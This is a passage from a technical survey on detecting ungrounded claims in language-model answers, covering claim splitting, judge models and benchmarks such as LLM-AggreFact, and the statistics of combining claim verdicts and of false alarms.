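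The split fails only the completeness test, since the two claims do not entail the original sentence. A better split keeps the hire as one claim and adds "The clinic hired the third doctor because demand had grown" as another. The second claim has to repeat part of the first, because a reason makes no sense without the thing it explains. A splitter instructed to make claims as small as possible, or to avoid all overlap, is more likely to produce the bad split.

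Splitting can also drop other words that connect or limit facts. "The director said that waiting times had fallen" can become "Waiting times had fallen", and "The clinic treats children only in emergencies" can become "The clinic treats children". Splitting prompts do not always guard against this. VeriScore's definition requires all necessary modifiers, but its examples are relative clauses and details of time and place, not reasons.

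NLI can also catch these losses. After the split, a program can use the claims as the premise and the original sentence as the hypothesis. If the claims do not entail the sentence, something is missing, and the judge should check the whole sentence as well. This adds a step for each sentence and requires a model that can detect the missing link, but detecting it here is probably easier than in a long source.

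### How often splits are good

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, all using GPT-4o to split the answers. The table shows how many of each method's claims followed from the answer and how much of the answer's checkable information they covered. The DnD method splits and rewrites in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable information covered |
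|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

The best methods seem close to solving faithfulness, but not completeness. Even Claimify left out about an eighth of the checkable information, and VeriScore left out well over a third. A perfect judge would still miss any errors in the omitted information.

GPT-4o also did the grading. In a hand check of 80 claims, it disagreed with the researchers on five (about 6%) about whether the claim followed from the answer. The small differences between the top methods therefore don't mean much, but the gap in coverage is far too large to be explained by grading disagreements.

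VeriScore had done much better in Song and colleagues' own study, where three raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. But the raters had to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content. The choice was easy because SAFE's lists contained items such as "3.2 is a number", and a list that left out a few facts could still win. The two results are compatible because VeriScore's lists contain little uncheckable content but too few claims.

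In a more recent comparison, Magomere and colleagues split 25 answers with four methods, which gave 429 sentences to annotate, roughly a hundred per method. Three of the researchers scored the splits by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, on whether the claims were checkable, faithful, clear, complete and free of repetition. FActScore matched the best methods on completeness but scored near zero on avoiding repetition. A small model the team had trained for the task scored high on all five criteria and beat a prompted model about 50 times its size on most of them.

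The study was blind, but FActScore's repetitive lists are easy to recognize, and the annotators were judging their own method against others. All three agreed 93% of the time on repetition but only 74% of the time on whether claims kept the original meaning, a criterion that matters far more for finding ungrounded claims.

### Repairing bad splits

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses fixed rules to check and repair a split. A grammar parser looks for claims that still contain more than one statement, and other rules check for missing names, missing numbers and near-duplicates. The program then splits compound claims, restores missing details, and deletes duplicates. If problems remain, the language model has one attempt to fix them.

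Tran and colleagues prove that the rule-based repair always stops if the parser makes no mistakes. Each active step removes at least one joint or one duplicate, so a split with k joints and d duplicate pairs needs at most k + d steps. The proof does not show that the repaired claims keep the sentence's meaning, and they often won't when the sentence states a cause. In one of the paper's examples, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" becomes one claim about the crash and one about the website. This split preserves every name and number and passes the atomicity check. Tran and colleagues worry that the second claim lacks the time, but not that the split loses the causal link. The rules also treat a "because" clause as a joint, so if a splitter correctly kept the clinic's reason for the hire, the repair could remove it.

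The measured gains are also narrow. On 100 sentences in the style of social media, rule repair cut the share of compound claims from 13.8% to 5.7% for Phi-3-mini, a small model, and from 8.7% to 4.0% for Qwen3-8B. However, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the builders of that test set used the same splitting logic as the repair. On 1,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had split, the rules changed nothing for either model, and letting Phi-3-mini repair its own output raised its share of compound claims from 4.7% to 7.2%.

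Magomere and colleagues try to prevent bad splits by training the splitter, Llama 3.1 8B. They first train it on about 13,700 examples written by a much larger model. In each example, the larger model picks out the checkable content, rewrites it to stand alone, lists relationships such as causes and comparisons, and then writes the claims. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the splitter produces several splits of a sentence and training favors those that score above the group's average. The score gives equal weight to correct format, whether the judge's verdict on the claims matches the known label, and a checklist that another model applies to each claim.

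On the Harrison Ford sentence, the trained splitter wrote four correct claims, and the judge passed them. Across six test sets, training raised average macro-F1 from 69.2% to 71.8%, while VeriScore's prompt scored 69.8% on the same model. But all of the gain came from four sets of biographies, the kind of text used in the reinforcement learning. On the other two sets, which have more varied answers, the trained model scored about one point lower than the same model with only the prompt.

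The checklist also doesn't compare the whole set of claims with the sentence. It only covers whether each claim is clear, has the details it needs and adds nothing, so a split that drops "because" can get full marks. The part of the score based on the judge's verdict would penalize the omission only if the missing link was the one error in the sentence. But using that part alone led the model to make fewer, coarser claims and do worse on unfamiliar text.

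Hu and colleagues deal more directly with causes that are lost in splitting. They give a model the definitions of the four errors and ask it to find and fix them in a finished split, which improved the final verdicts in all their tests. Their prompt includes a corrected version of the French visa example, which attaches the politician's criticism to both the claim about cancelled visas and the claim about deportations. This keeps the cause, but if the source doesn't support it, both claims fail, even though the visa cancellations and deportations are well documented. It would be better to state each event on its own and put the cause in a further claim, so that the judge can reject the cause without rejecting the events.

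## Judging whether a source supports a claim

The procedure's second premise is that the judge can decide each claim correctly, since a good split doesn't help otherwise. On hand-labelled claims, the best judges of late 2026 reach a balanced accuracy of about 80%. Some of their apparent errors are errors in the labels, but judges also make many real mistakes.

### Two kinds of judge

Some judges are small classifiers trained for this one task. They handle a claim in three steps:

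1. A program joins the source and the claim into one input, with a marker between them.
2. The model processes both texts together and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the source supports the claim.
3. The program passes the claim if the number is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

For "The clinic now opens all weekend", a good classifier might return 0.03. It gives no explanation.

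Other judges are large language models that follow a prompt, as CoNLI's judge does. *WinSyn* (2026), which describes a system for testing companies' question-answering tools, uses a typical prompt. The model has to mark each claim as supported, partially supported or unsupported, identify the passage that supports it, and add a brief reason. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved nearly every model they tested.

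In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which have features of both kinds. They can take any question, but they choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability instead of writing text.

### Cutting long sources into passages

Small classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a program has to cut long sources into passages. MiniCheck, a small judge introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024) by Tang, Laban and Durrett, uses passages of about 500 words that end at a sentence boundary. It scores the claim against each passage and keeps the highest score:

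score(claim) = max over all passages of P(passage supports claim)

This works if one passage contains all the support. But a long report might give a clinic's opening date in one passage and the date it hired its third doctor in another. The claim "The clinic hired its third doctor three years after opening" follows from the two passages together, but neither supports it alone. The judge might score the passages 0.2 and 0.3, so the claim would fail even though the report supports it. Adding or averaging the scores would not fix this, because the judge never receives both dates in the same input.

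Taking the highest score can also miss errors. "The clinic has three doctors" can pass because an earlier passage supports it, even if a later passage says that the third doctor never took up the post.

Oukelmoun and colleagues reduce both problems. They use the whole source as one passage, then cut it into halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages. A claim's score is its highest probability of entailment minus its highest probability of contradiction, and the two can come from different passages. The larger passages keep scattered support together, and the subtraction accounts for retractions. But each extra passage is another chance for the judge to wrongly return a high probability.

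Judgments are less accurate when the source passage is very short. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports a test of passages from one to 20 sentences long on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Accuracy was lower with fewer than five sentences, peaked at 94.3% with 15, and fell slightly with longer passages.

Many current models can read the whole source at once, but they still seem to be less accurate on long sources. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested two commercial decision models that read each source whole. Their balanced accuracy was about 80% on sources under 200 words and between 74% and 75% on sources of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets also changes with length, so length may not explain the whole drop. The distance between pieces of evidence may also matter. In *DocScope* (2026), models answered questions about long documents much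 less accurately when the relevant pages were far apart. That test did not involve checking claims, but a judge also has to combine scattered evidence.

### How MiniCheck learned to combine sentences

MiniCheck has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Tang and colleagues found that earlier classifiers often overlooked one fact among several in a sentence and struggled when the support was spread over several sentences. They designed training data to address both weaknesses, starting with about 400 claims from Wikipedia:

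1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that the clinic hired its third doctor three years after opening, they could be "The clinic opened in 2019" and "Its third doctor joined in 2022".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains the information in all these sentences but doesn't state the conclusion. This document supports the claim.
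4. GPT-4 writes further versions of the document, each with one sentence left out, so that the claim should lack support. Another check by GPT-4 removes the versions that still support the claim, which were 53% of them.
5. The researchers pair the documents with different combinations of the claim's facts.

As a result, the same statement is grounded in one document but not in another that is nearly identical. Topic and shared words don't distinguish the two documents, so a model has to learn to check for both sentences.

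The second method starts from real news articles, because documents written for the purpose are less natural. GPT-4 summarizes each third of an article in one sentence. The researchers then delete one sentence at a time from each third, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. They also pair each summary with the other two thirds of the article, which may support parts of the summary indirectly.

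The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an older NLI collection, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong. Trained on both sets, the model had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the benchmark described below. Without the 14,000 new examples, the average was 59.9%.

The automatic training labels contain many errors. Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the examples by hand and settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels about 79% of the time, while each researcher's first labels matched them 85% to 88% of the time on average. Training on many slightly unreliable labels evidently still works.

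### LLM-AggreFact and current scores

To test MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues combined ten human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Each item has a source, a claim and a label for whether the source supports the claim. Partial support counts as no support. Language models or older summarizers generated all the claims except those from Wikipedia.

| Material | Datasets | Ungrounded claims in test set |
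|---|---|---|
| News summaries | AggreFact-CNN, AggreFact-XSum | 10%, 49% |
| Summaries of interviews and council meetings | TofuEval-MediaSum, TofuEval-MeetingBank | 24%, 19% |
| Answers to questions | ClaimVerify, LFQA, ExpertQA, FactCheck-GPT | 27%, 41%, 20%, 76% |
| Steps in a model's reasoning | REVEAL | 77% |
| Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite | WiCE | 69% |

The overall score is the average of the balanced accuracies on each dataset, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one. In 2024, MiniCheck, a small model, scored 74.7%, nearly matching the 75.3% of GPT-4, the best large model, at a fraction of the price. AlignScore, the trained model that CoNLI was compared with, scored 70.4%.

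The benchmark has since gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. New scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2024. The table also gives each newer judge's average on the original ten datasets, which is calculated from the judge's published scores. The result for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, comes from *HalluGuard* (2025).

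| Judge | Year of result | Original ten datasets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 2024 | 74.7% | |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Nimble-v4-max, a decision model, had the highest score on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026. GauntletScore, a system that Hobbs and Hinson sell, asks two decision models about each part of a claim. It consults a general-purpose model unless both are confident that the claim has support, and it counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. GauntletScore's lead of 0.06 points across all eleven datasets is too small to show that it is better, because AggreFact-CNN has only 57 ungrounded test claims, and a different verdict on one of them would move the overall score by 0.08 points.

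The best score on the original ten datasets has risen by only about three points since GPT-4, even though language models have improved a lot in that time. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2% and the 2026 leaders score about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. This slow progress suggests that some of the labels are wrong or that the questions have no clear answer.

Judges with similar scores can make very different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with each of its three models on a sample of 2,992 claims:

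| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model | 32% | 11% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 33% | 11% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose model | 21% | 20% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 23% | 18% | 80.0% |

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* shows the same pattern on 495 other claims from the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra and a decision model called Jev had almost equal balanced accuracy, at 73.8% and 73.3%. But GPT-6 Astra missed fewer of the ungrounded claims, 14% compared with Jev's 23%. The published counts imply that it also wrongly flagged more of the grounded claims, about 27% compared with Jev's 18%.

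Which judge is better depends on how its results are used. Misses do more harm if answers go straight to customers, but if an expert reviews every flag, Hobbs and Hinson reasonably argue that frequent false alarms waste time and lead people to ignore the checker.

RAGTruth is probably the dataset closest to everyday use, since only 8% of its claims are ungrounded. GauntletScore flagged 91% of those, but also 15% of the grounded claims, so only about a third of its flags were correct. That is good enough for directing a reviewer's attention but not for deleting claims automatically.

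### Checking a question before there is an answer

A related check, done before the model answers, is whether a document contains enough information to answer the question. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to do this in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*. Despite the word "groundedness" in the title, the classifiers are not given an answer or a claim to check. They would judge the clinic note sufficient for "When did the clinic open?" whether the model then answered 2019 or 2018.

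The small models did well at this task. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, the best one was 90.2% accurate, compared with 95.5% for GPT-4o. On NewsQA, which uses news articles, the best scored 89.2% and GPT-4o 98.1%. The gap was much smaller on two sets that test whether a document is relevant to a search. However, the small models had an advantage because they were trained on examples from each set and GPT-4o was not.

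A check like this can stop a model from answering when the source contains nothing useful. It can't replace a judge, because a model can still misstate a source that does contain the answer.

### Finding evidence before giving a verdict

Better instructions can improve a language model judge without any training. In the method that Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, propose, one prompt covers the whole check. In a single chain of reasoning, the model has to:

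1. split the claim into smaller claims that together mean the same thing;
2. look for a passage in the source that supports or contradicts each one, and label it as entailed, contradicted or, if there is no such passage, neutral;
3. accept the original claim only if all the smaller ones are entailed.

For the claim "The clinic hired a third doctor in 2022 because demand had grown", the model should cite the sentence about 2022 as support for the hire, find no support for the reason, and reject the claim. The model has the original sentence throughout, so it may detect the omission if it drops the "because" when splitting the claim into parts.

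Eliav and colleagues compared this prompt with a simple request for a verdict, using eight models and three of the LLM-AggreFact datasets. Four models trained to reason before answering gained 3.8 points of accuracy on average, and four ordinary models gained 1.9. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 73.2% to 80.2% on ClaimVerify, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only one point on average and got worse on LFQA. All four ordinary models got worse on the interview summaries. If newer models already search for evidence without instructions, as they may, they would gain less.

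Searching for evidence seems to matter more than splitting. Eliav and colleagues added the instructions one at a time on a smaller sample. Average accuracy across the three datasets was 74.1% without them, fell to 73.3% with splitting alone, rose to 75.0% when the model also had to distinguish neutral from contradicted claims, and reached 76.4% when it had to find evidence.

Two of the researchers also examined how QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about 40 claims. The models cited the right evidence, or correctly found none, for about 70% of the smaller claims with the simple prompt and over 97% with the CLATTER prompt.

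In this check, the researchers judged that QwQ labelled 99% of the smaller claims correctly with the CLATTER prompt, and its final verdicts always followed from those labels. Yet on the full versions of the same two datasets, its verdicts matched the official labels only 72% and 80% of the time. The gap could partly be chance, since the sample is small. It could also mean that many official labels are questionable, or that people who read a model's reasoning become too willing to agree with it.

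### Verdicts on atomic claims

Models often give inconsistent verdicts, even on short claims. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested six language models on 1,000 pairs of sentences from the photo caption collection of Bowman and colleagues. Each model judged the whole second sentence and then the atomic claims in it. If a model judges that the first sentence entails the second, it should also judge that the first entails each of those claims.

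The verdicts were consistent with each other in 74% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4o, with the other models in between. An inconsistency means that at least one verdict is wrong or that the split lost some of the meaning, but consistent verdicts can still all be wrong. All six models were also less accurate when their overall verdict came from combining the atomic ones. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 88.5% to 81.9%.

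Splitting text too finely may cause some of the trouble. One of the atomic claims was "There is a purpose for people climbing a tree", and it's hard to say what would count as support for that.

In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) found a smaller effect in four small NLI classifiers. Their accuracy was 91.4% to 92.4% on whole sentences and 0.6 to 0.8 points lower when a program combined their verdicts on atomic claims. Huang calls this "substantially worse" in the abstract, which seems too strong for the overall gap, although 89% of the sentences contained only one fact. If the whole gap came from sentences with more than one fact, it would be about six or seven points among those. The test has no labels for individual atomic claims, so it doesn't measure how often the verdicts on them were right.

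Huang then built a training set of 625,000 atomic claims. Training on these claims instead of the original sentences raised the accuracy of three small models by 0.5 to 1.7 points on sentences with two facts. Accuracy rose by seven to ten points on sentences with three facts, but there were only 149 of them. The models did worse on the only 25 sentences with four facts. Training on short claims probably helps, but the test has too few complex sentences to show how much.

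### Hard cases

A judge can't check arithmetic just by matching words. Seo and colleagues tested a later, larger version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, on CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables and other structured data. The model scored a macro-F1 of 59.3%, compared with 75.1% for OpenAI's o1. On the test data drawn from LLM-AggreFact, the gap was only about three points. Extra training on claims that require several steps of reasoning raised a similar model's CoverBench score from 58.5% to 66.0%.

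Simple rules can't replace reasoning. GauntletScore, for example, has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In the benchmark test, this rule wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. One likely reason is that correct calculations and rounding often produce numbers that aren't in the source.

**Paraphrase.** A strict judge can reject a fair rewording. GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, while one of its decision models accepted 88% on its own. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents review 30 of the errors on WiCE, and most of the system's own mistakes came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or insisting on a trivial detail. A judge that is too lenient can make the opposite mistake and treat "patients" as a paraphrase of "most patients".

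**Unstated background knowledge.** To connect a source to a claim, a judge needs some knowledge that isn't in the source, such as that H₂O is water or that a weekend includes Sunday. But it should not use that knowledge in place of the source. The *WinSyn* prompt tells the judge to mark common knowledge as supported, so "Paris is the capital of France" would pass even if the source never mentioned Paris. This avoids pointless flags, but it also lets the judge decide what counts as common knowledge. A better rule would allow background knowledge for interpreting the source and give harmless common knowledge that isn't in the source its own label.

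**Conflicting sources.** If one retrieved page gives 2019 as the year the clinic opened and another gives 2018, a system that accepts support from any page, as MiniCheck does, will pass both dates. The scoring rule of Oukelmoun and colleagues would give both a score near zero. Either way, the reader doesn't learn that the pages disagree. The judge should report both passages, because "according to the source" is ambiguous when sources conflict. LLM-AggreFact doesn't score such cases separately, so a high score on it isn't evidence that a judge can handle them.

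### When people disagree about the label

Some claims have no clearly correct verdict. In one of MiniCheck's training examples, the claim is that a woman lived with a man and later married him in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge. The source says only that the couple lived there after the marriage. A reader could reasonably assume that the wedding took place there, or could reject the claim because the source doesn't say where they married.

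Seo and colleagues tried to find out how common such cases are. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets, after removing claims that were too vague to check. They then selected 344 where at least one of four strong models disagreed with the label and other models found the dissenting model's reasoning sound. Two people examined each of these and found that 159 were ambiguous, 117 had the wrong label, and the model was clearly wrong in the other 68.

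At least 16% of the whole collection was therefore ambiguous or mislabelled. The most common causes of ambiguity were missing context (38%) and unclear wording (30%), followed by unstated knowledge (20%) and numerical precision (10%). In one example, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club. Both names can refer to Manchester United, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname might disagree.

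Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the wrong labels raised o1's macro-F1 from 72.7% to 85.4%. The larger MiniCheck's score rose from 73.4% to 81.2%, but its rank fell from second to fifth among nine judges. The corrected scores probably overstate how good the judges are, because people examined only cases where a model disagreed with the label, and any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators remained. Seo and colleagues warn that the 16% doesn't apply to the full benchmarks, because their sample was filtered and balanced.

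Despite these limits, the study gives reason to doubt that a score of 80% means one real mistake in every five claims. It also suggests that a judge should be able to mark a claim as unclear and show the relevant passage, because a forced yes or no hides the reason for the doubt.

### Whether written reasons explain the verdict

A judge's written reason may not show how it reached its verdict. The output format in the *WinSyn* prompt puts the verdict before the passage and the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so unless it has already reasoned separately, the reason comes too late to influence the verdict and is at best a justification after the fact.

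Reasoning before giving a verdict can influence it, as the gains from CLATTER suggest, but it isn't always necessary. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that could answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and its accuracy was about the same both ways. The written steps may therefore have had little effect on the verdicts, though individual verdicts could have differed even with equal accuracy. Seo and colleagues still see a benefit in the steps, because people can read them and find mistakes.

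GauntletScore's record is more reliable in one respect, because a fixed rule calculates the verdict from the stored answers. A reviewer can see which answers decided the verdict, but the record doesn't show why a model gave any particular answer.

The most useful part of a judge's written reason is the passage it cites. A program can confirm that the passage is in the source, and a reader can decide whether it supports the claim, regardless of how the judge reached its verdict. A developer could test whether the verdict depended on that passage by deleting it from the source and running the judge again. If the claim still passes and nothing else in the source supports it, the verdict was not based on the cited passage.

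## From verdicts on claims to a verdict on the answer

A judge gives a verdict on each claim, but a developer often needs a single decision about the answer, such as whether to show it to a customer. The procedure's third premise is that the verdicts on claims can be combined into a reliable verdict on the whole answer. This can work for short answers, but with current judges it mostly fails for long ones.

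### Rules for combining scores

Suppose a judge scores each claim from −1 (clearly contradicted) to 1 (clearly supported), and a claim passes if it scores at least 0.5. For an answer with n claims scored s₁, …, sₙ, the main rules are:

- Any failure: the answer fails if at least one claim fails.
- Lowest score: the answer's score is min(s₁, …, sₙ).
- Share supported: the number of claims that pass, divided by n.
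- Harmonic mean: n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ).
- Geometric mean: (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n).

For the clinic answer, a judge might give 0.9 to the opening year, 0.9 to the two doctors, 0.8 to the hire in 2022, and 0.7, which is too high, to the claim that the clinic hired the doctor because demand had grown. The table shows the result for these four claims, and then for all five when "The clinic now opens all weekend" is added at −0.6.

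| Rule | Four claims | Five claims |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | Passes | Fails |
| Lowest score | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| Share supported | 100% | 80% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.82 | 1.55 (meaningless) |
| Geometric mean | 0.82 | No meaningful value |

None of the rules corrects the miss. The share of supported claims is useful for comparing systems, but it hides single errors in long answers, since an answer with one false claim in 30 still scores 97%. The two means only work with positive scores. With the fifth claim, the harmonic mean rises above the highest possible score. The geometric mean also fails, because two negative scores multiply to a positive number, so a second bad claim could raise the answer's score. Anyone using these means has to decide how to handle scores of zero or less, and that decision can matter more than the choice of mean.

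If the judge returns labels instead of scores, the usual strict rule is to give the answer the worst label among its claims. *RefChecker* (2024) does this, ranking contradiction worst, then neutral, then entailment.

Tests of these rules disagree, partly because they measure different things. Cheung (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, used two small models to score each sentence of answers about a company's staff handbook. The harmonic mean was best at separating correct answers from partly correct ones, with an F1 of 0.81, and taking the lowest score was worst, with 0.66. That is no better than accepting every answer, which would give an F1 of about 0.67 because the data has one answer of each kind per question. The lowest score may have done badly because it depends entirely on the judge's least reliable score. But this is weak evidence for the harmonic mean,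 because Cheung chose each rule's threshold to give the best F1 on the test data and doesn't explain how the method adjusts non-positive scores.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a simple average of the claim scores did better overall than the lowest score, the geometric mean or an average weighted by rank. The target in that test was the average of the grades for each claim, which favors averaging, so the result doesn't show which rule is best for finding answers that contain an error.

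### How false alarms accumulate

The any-failure rule follows from the idea that an answer is grounded only if all its claims are. Its weakness is that every extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of grounded claims, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that it flags a fully grounded answer with n claims is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 5%, a judge would wrongly reject 23% of sound answers with five claims, 40% with ten and 79% with 30. One decision model in Hobbs and Hinson's comparison flagged 11% of grounded claims, which would mean rejecting 44% of sound answers with five claims and 97% of those with 30. To reject no more than 5% of sound answers with 30 claims, a judge could wrongly flag only about one grounded claim in 600.

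Independence means that a false alarm on one claim does not change the chance of a false alarm on another. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because mistakes tend to cluster. A judge that misreads one passage may reject every claim that depends on it, and a splitter that repeats itself produces several claims that fail together. If all the mistakes in an answer came together, the rate would stay at 5% however long the answer was. The true rate is probably between 5% and the rate calculated under independence, and a developer can measure it by running the judge on answers that people have confirmed to be sound.

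A similar problem arises when a model can search for evidence several times. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on finding made-up references in bibliographies. Giving GPT-5.1 up to five database searches per reference raised the share of fakes it detected from 84% to 97%, but also raised false alarms from 41% to 48%. The models with search tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

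Strict combination is more likely to catch an answer that has several errors. If the judge misses each ungrounded claim 20% of the time, it misses both of two errors only 4% of the time, again assuming independence. However, an answer can also fail for the wrong reason. If an answer has 29 grounded claims and one ungrounded claim, a judge that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of grounded claims will flag the answer about 95% of the time. But in 15% of cases, it will miss the real error and flag only grounded claims. A test that scores only the verdict on the answer would count these cases as successes.

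*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks claims first against parts of the source and then against all of it. It flags an answer if any claim is contradicted or unsupported. On 2,675 answers, this gave a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.92. When the flagged text was compared with the text that was actually ungrounded, precision was only 0.40 and recall 0.59. Part of the gap comes from flagging a whole sentence for an error in a few words, but some of the correct verdicts on answers may also have been lucky.

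The balance between precision and recall also changes with the judge model. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, recall rose to 0.99 but precision fell to 0.66. On a smaller set of 408 answers, the same change raised recall from 0.72 to 0.98 and lowered precision only from 0.85 to 0.81. A developer who changes the judge should therefore measure false alarms again, even if the new model is better overall.

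For long answers, showing the reader which claims failed makes more sense than rejecting the whole answer, because the reader can dismiss a false alarm on one claim and still use the rest.

### When ungrounded claims are rare

Showing individual flags avoids the accumulation, but many of the flags will still be wrong if most claims are grounded. Suppose that 5% of claims are ungrounded, and a judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 claims, it correctly flags 40 of the 50 ungrounded ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 grounded ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are right. In general, if π is the share of claims that are ungrounded, r is the judge's recall and f is its false alarm rate,

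precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Catching every ungrounded claim would raise precision in this example to only 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. When ungrounded claims are rare, a developer who wants trustworthy flags should work on false alarms first.

According to *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector's recall and false alarm rate carry over to new data, but its precision does not. In practice, even those two rates can change if the new errors are subtler or the sources are harder to read.

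*HalluPeer* (2026) includes a test on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers. Annotators found hallucinations in only 20 of them. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total, so about one flag in 14 was right. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the other reviews, so more than four in five of its flags were right. The trained model is a reasonable choice if people will read all 272 flagged reviews. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.7 is better.

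In a medical audit, about half of the claims that a judge model rejected were real errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory, then had GPT-4.1-mini judge each claim against European guidelines. People reviewed all 606 claims that the judge initially rejected. Between 45% and 51% were real errors, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. Across all search methods, 235 rejections were the judge's mistakes, and another 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

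The judge's acceptances were much more reliable. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the estimated error rate was 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The rate is low partly because many of the claims were correct to begin with. A single run found only 36% to 41% of the known errors. Combining three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%, but combining runs also adds up their false alarms.

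Low precision can also come from faulty labels. When annotators rechecked the 408 answers in the smaller of Yu and colleagues' two test sets, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, any of the missing errors that a judge caught would have counted as false alarms. It is worth having someone read a sample of a judge's supposed false alarms before concluding that it flags too much.

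### HallDetect

HallDetect, which Oukelmoun and colleagues released in August 2026, uses a geometric mean with a strict cutoff. It is designed to run on one consumer graphics card and works in three steps:

1. A language model lists up to ten claims from the answer. The prompt tells it to copy each claim exactly, even if the claim seems wrong, so that it doesn't correct an error before the judge can find it.
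2. A small NLI classifier scores each claim with the rule described earlier: best entailment minus best contradiction, over up to 31 passages of the source.
3. The program takes the geometric mean of the scores, or sets it to 0 if any claim scores 0 or less. It flags the answer if the result is 0.5 or lower.

The first four clinic claims have a geometric mean of 0.82, so an answer with only those claims would pass. Adding the weekend claim, which scores −0.6, makes the result 0, and HallDetect flags the answer.

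Claims that the source doesn't address are harder to judge. Their probabilities of entailment and contradiction are both low, so their scores are near 0 and small differences decide the verdict. A claim at −0.01 makes the answer fail immediately. A claim at 0.03 makes it fail if there are four other claims at 0.9, because the geometric mean is 0.46. With nine other claims at 0.9, the mean rises to 0.64 and the answer passes. An invented detail is therefore more likely to get through in a longer answer. Part of a long answer may also go unchecked because of the ten-claim limit.

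Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect with three models extracting the claims, and compared it with running the same NLI classifier once on the whole answer and the whole source. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Dataset | HallDetect recall | HallDetect precision | Single check recall | Single check precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.96–1.00 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
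| FalseSum (altered summaries) | 0.86–0.95 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 0.82–0.95 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | 0.89–0.98 | 0.31–0.51 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

HallDetect misses far fewer errors than the single check. On QAGS-CNN/DM, its F1 was between 0.73 and 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the single check. But it also raises many false alarms. If about half of the summaries were ungrounded, as in the version of this set that Lei and colleagues used, HallDetect wrongly flagged between 58% and 78% of the grounded ones. Its balanced accuracy would then be between 0.61 and 0.69, below the single check's 0.70. HallDetect makes sense for an audit where missing an error would do serious harm, but it isn't clearly better overall.

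On TofuEval, nearly four in five flags were wrong, and precision was hardly better than the 0.20 of a baseline that only measures how similar the summary and source are. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that this is not good enough for practical use.

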